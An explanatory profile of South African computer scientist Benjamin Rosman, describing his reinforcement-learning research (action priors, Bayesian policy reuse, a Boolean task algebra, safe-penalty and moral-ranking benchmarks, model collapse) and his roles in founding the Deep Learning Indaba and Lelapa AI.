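# Benjamin Rosman: his career, research and public roles in artificial intelligence

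## How did Rosman train, and what did his Edinburgh doctorate contribute?

Benjamin Rosman is a South African computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning and robotics. He is a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg, where he directs the Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery (MIND) Institute. He co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly African summer school in machine learning, and Lelapa AI, a company that builds language technology for African languages. Since May 2026 he has chaired the panel that advises on South Africa's national AI policy. According to his official Wits biography, *Professor Benjamin Rosman*, his research centres on speeding up learning by generalising from related problems. This interest goes back to his doctorate.

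In this field, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and rewarding good results, so it learns which actions lead to them. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Transfer means using what the agent learned on earlier tasks to learn or solve a new one faster.

Researchers usually write a task down as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 100 that lies ten steps away is worth about 60 now. The optimal policy is the one that earns the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. A standard way to find it is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps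 a table of numbers Q(s,a), one for each state s and action a. Each number estimates the total reward that follows from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. After every step the agent moves the entry some way towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

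Here η sets the size of the correction. The agent must also try actions whose value it has not yet learned. The usual, crude method is to ignore the table with some small probability ε and pick an action at random. Early on in a large world, most of these random moves achieve nothing and some do damage. An agent that starts every task with an empty table has to go through this exploration each time, and much of Rosman's doctoral work concerns ways to avoid repeating it.

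### From Johannesburg to Edinburgh

Rosman earned his BSc at Wits in 2007 and two honours degrees in 2008 and 2009, according to Wits University's *Witsie named in TIME100 AI list for 2025* (2025). His honours degrees were in computer science and applied mathematics. In South Africa, an honours degree is a further year of study after the bachelor's.

Rosman (2014) gives the fullest first-hand account of his training in the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, *Learning Domain Abstractions for Long Lived Robots*. He recalls working remotely on a paper with George Konidaris, a reinforcement learning researcher, in the second year of his undergraduate degree. Konidaris had studied at Edinburgh but left before Rosman arrived. They found they had similar interests, and Konidaris later introduced Rosman to other people in the field.

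Rosman went to the University of Edinburgh for a master's degree in artificial intelligence where, by his own account, he chose the modules that sounded coolest. He was won over to robotics by a single lecture from Subramanian Ramamoorthy, which drew on ideas from almost every computer science and applied mathematics module Rosman had taken. Ramamoorthy later supervised his master's thesis, and Rosman, who had planned to do a doctorate elsewhere, stayed to work with him. He completed his PhD in 2014 (University of Edinburgh, 2025).

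The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's public research organisation, partly funded Rosman's doctorate, and he worked there after returning home, according to Wits University's profile *Professor Benji Rosman*. Rosman thanks Simukai Utete and the CSIR's Mobile Intelligent Autonomous Systems group for financial and moral support, without which he says the work would not have been possible.

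### What a long-lived robot should keep

The thesis starts from an imagined hospital robot that assists patients and staff with different needs and habits, and has to fetch and handle objects that nobody listed in advance. Its designers cannot program every constraint, and the robot cannot learn each errand from scratch. Storing every past experience in a table would not help it with an errand it has never run. Rosman therefore asked what such a robot should extract from its experience, and how it could reuse that knowledge. His three answers concerned how objects sit in relation to each other, which actions tend to be sensible, and how to choose quickly among behaviours the robot already has.

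### Spatial relations from points of contact

For a robot moving a hospital bed, whether the patient is on the bed or beside it matters more than the exact shape of either. Rosman set out to learn such relations from point clouds, which are sets of three-dimensional coordinates that a pair of cameras can supply. He trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the points of two objects to find the surface that separates them with the widest margin. The surface needs the most detail where the objects touch or nearly touch, so the data points that determine its position cluster there. The centre of each cluster is a contact point. Lines between the contact points of one object form a rough skeleton, which he called a contact point network.

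The program names the relation between two objects by measuring the displacement from a contact point on one to a contact point on the other and comparing it with labelled examples. A short vertical displacement usually means "on", and a sideways one usually means "adjacent".

Rosman photographed 128 pairs of objects, including a golf ball, wooden blocks, a stone, a cloth and several toys. When he classified each image using the rest, the program recognised 64 of 70 cases in which one object was simply on the other. It recognised only 12 of 30 in which an object was both on and adjacent to its neighbour, and usually called these "on". In a separate test on 33 held-out images containing 49 relationships, it classified "on" correctly 40 times and "adjacent" 39 times. The "adjacent" score is more impressive, because "on" held in about three-quarters of the cases in the first test. If the held-out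 images had a similar mix, a program that always predicted "on" would have scored nearly as well on that relationship.

The skeletons could also help a robot transfer what it learned in one scene to another. A plastic goat standing on an L-shaped block and a pair of hinged blocks resting on the same support look nothing alike, but in both scenes the skeletons enclose a hole. A robot that had learned to reach through the hole and lift the top object in one scene could try the same movement in the other. Rosman did not test this on a robot, and he described the work on relations as a proof of concept. It covered only two relations, and the method needed to know which way was up and to have the objects already separated from the background and from each other.

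### Action priors

Different tasks in the same building share a good deal of local behaviour. For example, an agent crossing a corridor should avoid the walls whatever its task. Rosman captures this shared behaviour with action priors. An action prior is a set of probabilities over the actions available in a given state, which the agent builds up from policies that solved earlier tasks.

The agent builds it by counting. For each state s and action a it keeps a number

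$$\alpha_s(a) = \alpha^0_s(a) + \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,U^{\pi}_s(a)$$

where $U^{\pi}_s(a)$ is 1 if the earlier policy π ranks a as the best action in s (or as joint best) and 0 if it does not. The weight w(π) lets a designer trust some policies less than others; Rosman set it to 1 throughout his experiments. The starting count $\alpha^0_s(a)$ stands for tasks that the agent has not met.

Suppose an agent in one square of a maze can go up, right, down or left, and each action starts with a count of 1. Of three earlier policies that passed through the square, two chose "up" and one chose "right". The counts are now 3, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 7, so on the next task the agent explores "up" with an average probability of 3/7, "right" with 2/7, and "down" and "left" with 1/7 each. These are averages because the agent draws its probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets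 of probabilities that add up to one, whose mean is each count divided by the total. Rosman also tried using the plain proportions, and they worked about as well.

The prior affects only the exploratory moves. With probability 1 − ε, the agent still takes the action with the highest value in its Q-table. Otherwise, it uses the counts to draw an action instead of choosing uniformly at random. No action's probability falls to zero, so Q-learning keeps its usual guarantee of finding the optimal policy in the long run.

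The agent counts choices rather than averaging the policies or their Q-values because reward scales differ between tasks, and a task with large rewards would dominate the average. Averaging can also produce bad movements. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, the average goes straight into it. Counting keeps left and right as options and gives "forward" almost no weight.

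Rosman tested the idea in a simulated maze of 23 by 23 squares, with corridors arranged in a lattice. The agent gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for bumping into a wall. It first learned optimal policies for 10 random goals, and the counts from these guided its exploration on 10 new ones. It collected positive rewards from the start and converged sooner than ordinary Q-learning, which spent its early episodes learning about the walls. The comparison leaves out the training needed to learn the first 10 policies. Rosman treats that training as a one-off, which is fair if the robot stays in the building long enough for faster learning on new goals to make up for it.

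In the same chapter, Rosman scattered the obstacles at random, so that the layout changed from task to task. Priors tied to particular squares then did worse than no prior at all, because they were based on routes through earlier mazes. He fixed this by attaching the counts to what the agent perceives, in this case which of the eight surrounding squares are blocked. A rule such as not going north when there is a wall to the north holds in any maze, and this version beat both the square-by-square prior and plain Q-learning.

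Rosman tested how much the agent should perceive by comparing several sets of features in a simulated factory, where a robot had to collect materials and assemble components. The most detailed set described the robot's own square, the eight around it and the state of the job, giving 786,432 possible observations. A set that left out the diagonal squares had only 3,072 possible observations and worked better, because the 80 training policies provided too little data for reliable counts across the larger set. A set containing only the contents of the four adjacent squares did almost as well.

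A more basic weakness is that the method assumes the earlier tasks represent the later ones. In the example above, if a hundred earlier policies pass through the square and none of them goes down, "down" receives on average 1/104 of the exploratory moves. If the new goal lies that way, the prior makes it harder to find than random exploration would, since random exploration gives "down" a quarter of the moves. A larger starting count reduces this effect but weakens the prior when the tasks do resemble each other. Rosman also argues that action priors make exploration safer because they steer the agent away from moves that no successful policy made. This holds only if no later task requires a move that was dangerous in earlier ones.

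He also used the counts to give directions. An advisory system tracks a person's movements through a building, without information about their destination, and compares them with the movements of people who knew their way. If the person seems to be moving aimlessly, the system suggests the directions that others commonly took from that spot. In a simulated maze with eight possible goals, this advice raised the average reward of a randomly moving walker from about 50 to about 900 out of 1,000. The walkers were programs that always followed the advice, and the system had already been given expert routes to all eight goals, so the result is little evidence of how well it would help lost visitors in a real hospital.

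### Bayesian policy reuse

Action priors help an agent that has time to learn, but some tasks end too soon for that. A telephone service has only a few exchanges before the caller hangs up, and a ranger's drone has only a few flights before the poachers leave. For such cases Rosman developed Bayesian policy reuse, in which the agent picks from a library of existing policies instead of learning a new one during the task. He did this part of the thesis with Majd Hawasly, M. M. Hassan Mahmud and Pushmeet Kohli. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) later described the method in full, with Rosman and Hawasly as equal first contributors.

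The method sorts tasks into types. Two tasks belong to the same type if every policy in the library gets the same reward on both, within a chosen margin. Before deployment, the agent runs every stored policy on every known type and records the rewards and signals each pairing tends to produce. A signal is anything observable that correlates with performance, such as the final score or the sequence of states visited.

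When a new task arrives, the agent does not know its type. It holds a belief β, which is a probability for each known type, and revises it after each attempt. If it tries policy π and observes signal σ, Bayes' rule gives

$$\beta_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \frac{P(\sigma \mid \tau, \pi)\,\beta_{\text{old}}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\sigma \mid \tau', \pi)\,\beta_{\text{old}}(\tau')}$$

A type gains probability when it would have made the observed signal likely. The simplest way to choose the next policy is to pick the π that maximises expected reward U under the current belief β, $\sum_\tau \beta(\tau)\,E[U \mid \tau,\pi]$. This can get stuck on a policy that performs well enough to keep being chosen but provides too little information to reveal a better one, so Rosman and colleagues also tried rules that value the information a trial might provide.

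Their golf example illustrates the arithmetic. A simulated robot has four clubs, which send the ball 215, 180, 150 and 115 yards on average. It has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. It faces a new hole 179 yards away, but cannot measure the distance and can tell only roughly how far a shot has missed. It starts with a probability of 1/4 for each practice hole and happens to pick the longest club. The ball flies 35 yards too far, which the robot registers as "20 to 50 yards over".

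The longest club's shots vary with a standard deviation of 8 yards. If they follow a bell curve, the chance of that signal, a shot landing 20 to 50 yards over, is about 73% on the 170-yard practice hole, 3% on the 150-yard hole and close to zero on the other two. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the new hole is "something like the 170-yard hole" is then about 96%. The best club for that hole is the 180-yard one, which is also the right choice for 179 yards, and the robot uses it from the second shot on. Across 100 random holes between 120 and 220 yards, the robot had typically found a club by its second shot that could bring the ball within 10 to 15 yards of the hole.

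The wildlife reserve was a harder test, with 68 places where poachers might be and one stored search policy for each. Trying every policy in turn could take 68 flights. Three of the six selection rules settled on a policy in about 15 flights, and a rule based on the expected improvement over the current best estimate was faster. The other two had not settled after 50 flights. These figures average only 10 random tasks, so the ranking of the rules is less certain than the general result. Over 50 tasks, the best version also beat UCB1, a well-known method for choosing among options of unknown value. UCB1 uses each flight to update only its estimate for the policy just tried, whereas a change in the belief alters the estimates for all 68.

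That advantage depends on running every policy on every type in advance. With 68 of each, that means 4,624 pairings, each run several times if the signals are noisy. Rosman and colleagues acknowledge that the competing methods use different information. They also say their method works most efficiently when tasks fall into natural clusters, and they leave open how to find those clusters.

Rosman assumes that the training phase is long enough for the agent to meet the types of task that matter, and that these types cover the range of possible tasks well enough for a new one to look like a mixture of them. He suggests that if the agent's belief is spread over several types, this could serve as a warning that the task is unlike any in the library. It might, but the probabilities must add up to one, so an unfamiliar task can push nearly all of the probability onto whichever known type fits least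 badly. The researchers' measure of success, regret, also hides this problem because it compares the agent's reward only with that of the best policy in the library. An agent can therefore get a perfect score by quickly finding the best of 68 policies, even if all of them are useless for the task.

One application was tested with three people. In a simple video game, a program inferred each player's skill from play and adjusted the speed of a ball to suit it. The experimenters imitated different skill levels by enlarging the ball and making its motion erratic. The adaptive version beat the best single fixed speed at every mixture of skill levels. With simulated players, however, a fixed speed did slightly better when skill levels varied little, because there was not much to adapt to.

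Apart from that game and the photographs of objects, the experiments took place in simulation. Rosman saw that contact points could supply the features for action priors, which could in turn give policy reuse a better starting belief than a uniform one. He left building the combined system and testing it on a physical robot to future work.

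## What did he do at the CSIR and in his laboratory at Wits?

After Edinburgh, Rosman worked in the CSIR's Mobile Intelligent Autonomous Systems group, which had supported his doctorate. He later told Wits University that at the time he was "one of the only people in Africa doing reinforcement learning". He added that a visiting expert today would easily find a roomful of people able to discuss the subject in depth.

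For several years he held posts at both the CSIR and Wits. The student newspaper Wits Vuvuzela describes him as a visiting lecturer at Wits in 2014. A Deep Learning Indaba biography from about 2019 lists him as a principal researcher at the CSIR and a senior lecturer at Wits. The Conversation's biography, from 2020 or later, lists him as an associate professor and does not mention the CSIR. He also directed a national programme for postgraduate training in e-science. By 2024, Wits was calling him a full professor.

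### The RAIL Lab

Rosman runs the Robotics, Autonomous Intelligence and Learning (RAIL) Laboratory at Wits. It was probably founded in 2014. Wits Vuvuzela gives that date, which fits the rest of his career, but the same article wrongly dates the first Deep Learning Indaba to 2019 instead of 2017. In July 2024 the newspaper reported that the lab had more than 40 students and 12 research supervisors.

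Those numbers do not show that RAIL is Africa's largest AI lab. Wits University makes the looser claim that RAIL is "one of the largest AI research labs in the southern hemisphere", but gives no headcount or comparison to support it. Its figures of 18 academics in fundamental AI research and over 400 postgraduates are for the whole School of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics.

The RAIL Lab lists among its robots a humanoid called Pepper, a four-legged Unitree A1, a two-armed Yumi, an underwater vehicle and several drones. But in The Citizen's *Robotics and AI*, Rosman described the work as primarily theoretical, with warehouse robots and crop management as possible applications.

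One of the lab's robotics projects is at the Sterkfontein Caves, a fossil site important to the study of human origins. According to Wits University's *Bots with brains* (2025), the team wants legged robots, wheeled vehicles and drones to map the caves together, find places to excavate and collect data where people cannot safely go. The university does not report a completed survey. Rosman says the difficulty is that a robot has to work out which skills a long task needs, learn them, and choose when to use each one.

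### Combining skills with AND, OR and NOT

The Bayesian policy reuse method from Rosman's doctorate could do no better on a new task than the best policy already in its library. His best-known work at Wits, developed with his colleagues Geraud Nangue Tasse and Steven James, lets an agent build policies that are not in the library, without further training. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) treats tasks as logical statements. An agent that has learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares should be able to collect blue squares, or anything except blue squares, on request.

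Their proof needs some strong assumptions. All the tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and the outcome of every action is certain. Rewards differ between tasks only at the terminal states, where an attempt ends. For the full algebra, the reward at each terminal state must also be one of just two values, depending on whether that state is a goal of the task.

Ordinary Q-values are not enough for this. They give the value of the best available outcome, which usually means the nearest wanted goal. If two tasks share a goal that is nearest for neither, the agent may have learned nothing about how to reach it. The researchers therefore added the goal to the table. The extended value Q̄(s,g,a) is the value of taking action a in state s when the agent is heading for goal g, with a large penalty for ending anywhere else. The logical operations then become arithmetic on these tables:

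$$\bar Q_{A\,\mathrm{OR}\,B}=\max(\bar Q_A,\bar Q_B),\qquad \bar Q_{A\,\mathrm{AND}\,B}=\min(\bar Q_A,\bar Q_B)$$

$$\bar Q_{\mathrm{NOT}\,A}=(\bar Q_U+\bar Q_\varnothing)-\bar Q_A$$

Here U is the task in which every goal is desired, and ∅ is the task in which none is. To act, the agent finds the goal and action with the highest value in the combined table.

Their first test used a grid of four rooms with a goal in the centre of each. The agent learned two base tasks, reaching either of the top rooms (T) and reaching either of the left rooms (L). It lost 0.1 for each step and received a reward of 2 for reaching a wanted goal. If an unwanted goal gives no reward and the agent stands 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps from the four goals, its best first move towards each goal has the following values.

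| Goal (steps away) | T | L | T OR L | T AND L | NOT L | T AND NOT L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top right (10) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom left (15) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Bottom right (20) | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The top right room has the highest value in the last column, so the agent goes there, although it never trained on that room as a separate task. Similarly, "L AND NOT T" selects the bottom left room, "T AND L" the top left, and "neither T nor L" the bottom right. Joining these four tasks with OR can produce any set of these goals. Four goals have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, including the empty one, so two base tasks yield 16 solvable tasks.

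In general, K base tasks can distinguish 2^K goals and so yield 2^(2^K) tasks, or 256 tasks for three base tasks and 65,536 for four. A method that Rosman published with Benjamin van Niekerk and others in 2019 could combine tasks only with OR, so it got three tasks from two base tasks. Extended values take more experience to learn, but the number of base tasks needed grows much more slowly with the number of goals. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues put 40 goals in the four rooms, their agent needed 7 base tasks and the OR-only method needed 40.

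They also tried the method in a simple video game, where a neural network had to estimate the values from images of 84 by 84 pixels. The game had squares and circles in three colours. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could, without more training, collect objects that were blue or square, both, or only one of the two. The two tasks could not be combined to pick out purple circles, because neither separates purple from beige.

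### What later work added and relaxed

In 2022, Nangue Tasse and co-authors extended the algebra to agents that face a stream of unknown tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) credits this extension with guarantees on how well an agent's skills generalise. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the combined policy is guaranteed only to come within a bound of the best one.

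The original algebra also cannot express order. It can express "reach a top room that is not on the left", but not "fetch the post, then take it to the office, and never touch the plants". *Skill Machines* (2022) adds this ability. The agent converts the instruction into a small diagram of stages, each with its own Boolean expression. It combines its learned skills to satisfy the current expression, then moves to the next stage. This takes little or no further learning.

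Researchers outside the group simplified the method. In the table above, the top left room has the value 1.5 in every column where it is a wanted goal and −0.5 in every other column. The other rooms also have just two values each. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this always holds when the outcome of every action is certain. An agent therefore needs to learn only the tasks U and ∅, however many goals there are. For any new task, it copies the entry from U for each wanted goal and from ∅ for the rest. In their experiments, learning more base tasks did not improve performance. They credit the 2022 extension with the first observation of the pattern.

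The algebra is still correct, but this result makes the headline numbers less impressive. The 16 tasks are the subsets of four goals, and an agent that has learned to reach each goal separately can already do any of them, so the useful achievement is learning to reach every goal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also show that learning each goal separately can fail. If an agent heading for one goal can accidentally end up in another, its best route depends on whether the task includes that other goal too. In the worst case every subset of goals needs its own policy, and 40 goals have about a trillion subsets.

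All of this assumes that someone has already told the agent its goals. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to find skills in recordings of behaviour that have no labels for actions, rewards or skills. Rosman is the third of five authors. The program first assigns each frame to one of a fixed number of skills, with a penalty for switching labels between nearby frames. It then shortens each run of identical labels to a single symbol and looks for repeated pairs. If the shortened sequence is "wood, table, pickaxe, wood, table, sword", the program replaces "wood, table" with a new symbol, which becomes a higher-level skill. Repeating this produces a tree of skills made from smaller skills.

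The researchers tested the program on Minecraft and on Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game. They measured how much its segments overlapped with the true ones, and compared the program with two older methods that also received the action labels and the correct order of skills.

| Task | New method | CompILE | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, gather wood and stone | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Craftax, make a stone pickaxe in a fixed order | 66% | 45% | 30% |
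| Minecraft, 14 types of skill | 38% | 6% | 14% |

The older methods did better on the easiest task and worse on the harder ones, despite having extra information. An agent that used the discovered tree learned to make a wooden pickaxe in Craftax within about 30,000 steps, while one that started from basic movements never learned to make one. In Minecraft, the agent with the discovered tree collected a log half the time, while an agent given the true tree collected one every time. Using the skills still required recordings with action labels.

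The trees are the weaker part of the result. The program found a different tree for each of the 500 Minecraft recordings, although all of them showed the same task. Harvey and colleagues explain that their method finds repeats only when they match exactly, so one mislabelled segment is enough to hide a repeated skill. They suggest using a probabilistic method instead.

### Safe behaviour from rewards alone

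The Boolean algebra relied on a penalty large enough to keep the agent out of the wrong goals. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), on which Rosman is the last of five authors, uses a similar penalty to keep agents out of danger. Designers often guess how large a penalty to attach to unsafe states. If it is too small, the agent may accept the danger to save time, and if it is too large, learning slows down. The usual alternative is to give the agent a separate measure of cost and a limit on it, but someone has to design those too.

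The researchers instead calculate a threshold for the penalty:

$$\bar R_{\min}=\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards. D is the longest average time an agent can take to reach an ending. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, and falls towards 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. With rewards from −0.1 to 1, D = 20 and C = 1, the threshold is −22. If C falls to 0.5, the threshold doubles to −44.

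They prove that any harsher penalty makes the best policy one that minimises the chance of an unsafe ending. They also state that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong as written. For example, if an agent can move either to a goal worth 1 or into lava, the formula gives a threshold of −1.1, but the agent will choose the goal even if the penalty for entering the lava is only −0.5.

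Calculating C and D requires examining every possible policy, so in practice the agent uses the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far. This shortcut sets C to 1, which is correct only when the outcome of every action is certain. When outcomes are uncertain, the proof does not cover the shortcut, and the agent has to rely on its penalty growing as it encounters danger.

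In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the attempt. Over 10 runs, the robot failed far less often with the learned penalty than with a standard learning algorithm or two that limit a separate cost. It also earned less reward, because it took longer and more cautious routes. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only dangers that end the task and treats them all as equally bad, so it cannot rank breaking a vase as better than hitting a baby.

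### Ranking moral rules

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), on which Rosman is the seventh of nine authors, is about that kind of ranking. The researchers built 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The agent has an ordinary task, such as reaching a square, and the benchmark scores its moral conduct separately, using a "morality chain", a list of rules in strict order of priority. The agent gets a score from 0 to 1 on each rule, and its final score is a weighted average of these. The weights fall so steeply down the list that a small improvement on a higher rule outweighs everything below it. With two rules and the researchers' usual setting, the weights are 200 and 1.

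In one scenario a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards three people, or push one bystander into its path. The rules are to avoid harming anyone by direct physical action and to minimise deaths. The researchers' formula gives these scores:

| Choice | Deaths | Direct harm ranked first | Deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
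| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the order changes the best choice from the lever to the push, as intended. The table also shows a weakness of the single score. When direct harm ranks first, letting two more people die lowers the agent's score by only 0.002, so an agent can score close to 1 despite seriously failing the second rule. The benchmark also reports separate scores for each rule, which are more informative.

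The researchers compared four learning methods and an agent that moved at random, across 14 combinations of chain and scenario. Subtracting a moral cost from the ordinary reward, the simplest way of using the rules, worked best every time, scoring between 0.79 and 0.996. Constrained policy optimisation, which limits the cost instead, scored between 0.47 and 0.91. PPO-Lagrangian, which is also meant for safe learning, did worse than random movement in 13 of the 14 cases.

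Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing safe-learning methods often fail at moral trade-offs, and their results support this for the methods they tried. The results are weaker evidence about moral reasoning, because the winning agent was trained on a penalty derived from the same chain later used to grade it. It learned to follow rules that a designer had already written, ranked and turned into numbers. The researchers also note that a strict order cannot represent dilemmas in which two duties are equally important.

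### Model collapse and low-resource communities

Rosman also co-authored a Wits study of what happens when each generation of learners learns from the previous one. Devon Jarvis, a lecturer at Wits, led the study, and Richard Klein and Andrew Saxe were the other co-authors. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and TechCentral reported on it in 2026. They found that language-like data became more regular as it passed through generations of neural networks, but only if the networks had enough layers. The networks were deliberately simplified mathematical models, so the findings suggest why scale might matter in large language models, but the study did not test any.

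Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers train generative models on the output of earlier ones. With each generation, common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear. In *Position*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that this will hurt low-resource communities first and most, meaning groups that have little data online or lack the money and computing power to gather data and train models. Rosman is the third of the paper's five authors.

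Part of their argument is about the cost of real text. In one theoretical model, cutting a system's error to a tenth requires ten times as much data, such as 10,000 examples instead of 1,000. If a tenth of the data is synthetic, the same improvement requires 100,000 examples. Richer communities can pay people to produce more real text, while poorer ones may have to fill the gap with synthetic text and make the problem worse.

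Jarvis and colleagues also expect the synthetic share to rise faster in poorer communities. AI makes text easy to produce everywhere, so the amount of synthetic text may depend on population, whereas the amount of human text online depends on access and money. If two communities of equal size each generate 10 units of synthetic text, and one has 100 units of human text while the other has 10, the synthetic share is 9% in the first and 50% in the second. This is a conjecture about how people will use AI, and they concede that if the share is the same everywhere, high-resource languages might initially be harmed more.

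Other researchers doubt that collapse will be severe, since some experiments show models stabilising after a few generations, particularly with enough real data. Jarvis and colleagues reply that many languages lack enough real data. This answers the general objection well, but it does not show how quickly models would deteriorate in any particular language.

Their evidence on that point is thin. They used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to measure how unpredictable sentences in several languages were. Indonesian and Albanian scored higher than English and French, which places them nearer the rare end of the model's range. When the researchers added generated sentences, the distributions moved closer together. However, the languages that moved most were Swedish and Polish, which are not the clearest examples of low-resource languages. Also, collapse occurs when successive models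 are trained on generated text, but the test as described only mixes such text into a sample. The researchers call the result preliminary. They want low-resource communities to lead further work, including studies of languages such as Swahili, which build long words from many parts, and of speech that switches between languages.

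## Which institutions has he helped to build, and how has he been recognised?

Rosman and his co-authors want low-resource communities to lead the research on model collapse in their own languages. That takes trained people, places for them to work and money to pay them. Since 2017 Rosman has helped to start a summer school, a company and a research institute that try to provide these.

### The Deep Learning Indaba

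In 2016 the leading machine learning conference, then called NIPS, accepted no papers with an author from an African research institution. More than 1,000 of that year's authors worked at American institutions. Mohamed (2017), in *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, reports that the African count had been zero for ten years. He admits the measure is crude, because it covers only accepted papers at one conference and leaves out Africans working abroad. He thought a country's position could change, since India also had no papers there in 2006 but had about 20 authors a year by 2017.

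Rosman was one of the eight organisers of the first Deep Learning Indaba, held at Wits from 10 to 15 September 2017, when he worked at both the CSIR and Wits. "Indaba" is Zulu for a gathering, and deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. The other organisers were Shakir Mohamed, a Wits graduate at the AI company DeepMind; Ulrich Paquet, also of DeepMind; Stephan Gouws of Google; Vukosi Marivate and Nyalleng Moorosi of the CSIR; Willie Brink of Stellenbosch University; and Richard Klein of Wits. George Konidaris, Rosman's collaborator from his undergraduate days, sat on the advisory board, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Organising Committee*.

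They began planning in February with a small series of lectures in mind. Rosman told the SA Jewish Report (*Benji Rosman brings AI to Africa*) that he "jumped on it wholeheartedly", and that the Indaba changed his view of the rest of the continent, about which he had known nothing. His school at Wits, Computer Science and Applied Mathematics, helped to host the event. The Indaba was not yet a legal organisation, so Wits handled the sponsors' money, the contracts and the insurance. It also supplied the lecture theatre and computer laboratories, and waived its administration fee.

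Almost 750 people applied to attend the first Deep Learning Indaba in 2017. Mohamed says almost 300 attended, from 22 African countries, whereas Wits University gives 330. If Mohamed left out the 18 speakers and eight organisers, that would explain most of the difference, but this is a guess. A figure of 600 is too high for 2017, when the organisers had budgeted for only 350 people. It is closer to the 650 delegates that Wikipedia's *Deep Learning Indaba* gives for the second event, at Stellenbosch in 2018.

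The organisers acknowledged that they could not afford to bring many students from outside South Africa and that few academics came. Women made up 26% of attendees, a larger share than among applicants, but the organisers said they had not made full use of the selection process to improve racial representation.

The Indaba grew quickly at first, then levelled off for several years. The Rockefeller Foundation, a sponsor, expected more than 700 researchers in Nairobi in 2019. Wits University puts attendance in 2023 at 800, and the Deep Learning Indaba (2025) reports just over 700 in Dakar in 2024. For the 2025 event in Kigali, Rwanda, the Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026) counts 988 people in person and more than 200 online, or roughly 1,200 in total. The organisers' count is preferable to the SA Jewish Report's figure of about 1,300. Another 6,000 people attended IndabaX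 events, which local groups run in 47 African countries.

By 2025 the organisers had also dealt with some of the problems they found in 2017. They gave 390 travel grants, up from about 70 at the first event, and 40% of attendees were women. They ran a mentorship programme with 135 pairs and published their first formal proceedings, accepting 19 of about 95 papers. Several research communities started as Indaba workshops, including Masakhane, which works on African languages.

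It is harder to say how much of Africa's progress in AI is due to the Indaba. Its trustees acknowledge that they had not systematically measured its effects on careers and institutions. Attendees gave it 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about future study or careers, but people who travel to a summer school are likely to be keen on the subject already. The organisers have now started to survey attendees when they leave, and again after six months and a year. This will give better evidence, although they would still need to know how similar people fared without the Indaba.

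The 2026 Indaba took place at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos, Nigeria, from 2 to 7 August. Its theme was "Sovereign Intelligence", which the Deep Learning Indaba defines as Africa's ability to build, look after and understand its own systems and data.

Rosman's current position in the Deep Learning Indaba is less clear than his part in founding it. Wits University calls him a founder and organiser, and iAfrikan, the Indaba's media partner, called him a trustee in 2025. But the Charity Commission's *Trustees DEEP LEARNING INDABA LIMITED*, in the official register for England and Wales, lists only Mohamed, Paquet, Marivate and Kathleen Siminyu. The Indaba lists the same four trustees for 2025 and does not include Rosman on any of that year's committees. He is also missing from its *2026 Organisers*, which covers the trustees as well. He attended in 2025, and iAfrikan interviewed him there.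 The safest description is that he is a co-founder who still takes part, and that others now run the organisation.

### Lelapa AI

African languages are an obvious gap for a local company to fill. In a study summarised by the Deep Learning Indaba, Hussen and colleagues (2025) found that current language models support only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. They blame the shortage of data, the cost of training, and tokenisation, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. A tokeniser designed around English can break an African word into many fragments, so a sentence takes more computing to process than it would in English.

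Rosman co-founded the language technology company Lelapa AI and is its chief science officer. Lelapa AI's *The Team* lists Marivate from the Indaba, Konidaris, and Pravesh Ranchod, all of whom Rosman already knew. It also lists Pelonomi Moiloa, an engineer who studied at Wits, and Jade Abbott, the chief technology officer, who co-founded Masakhane.

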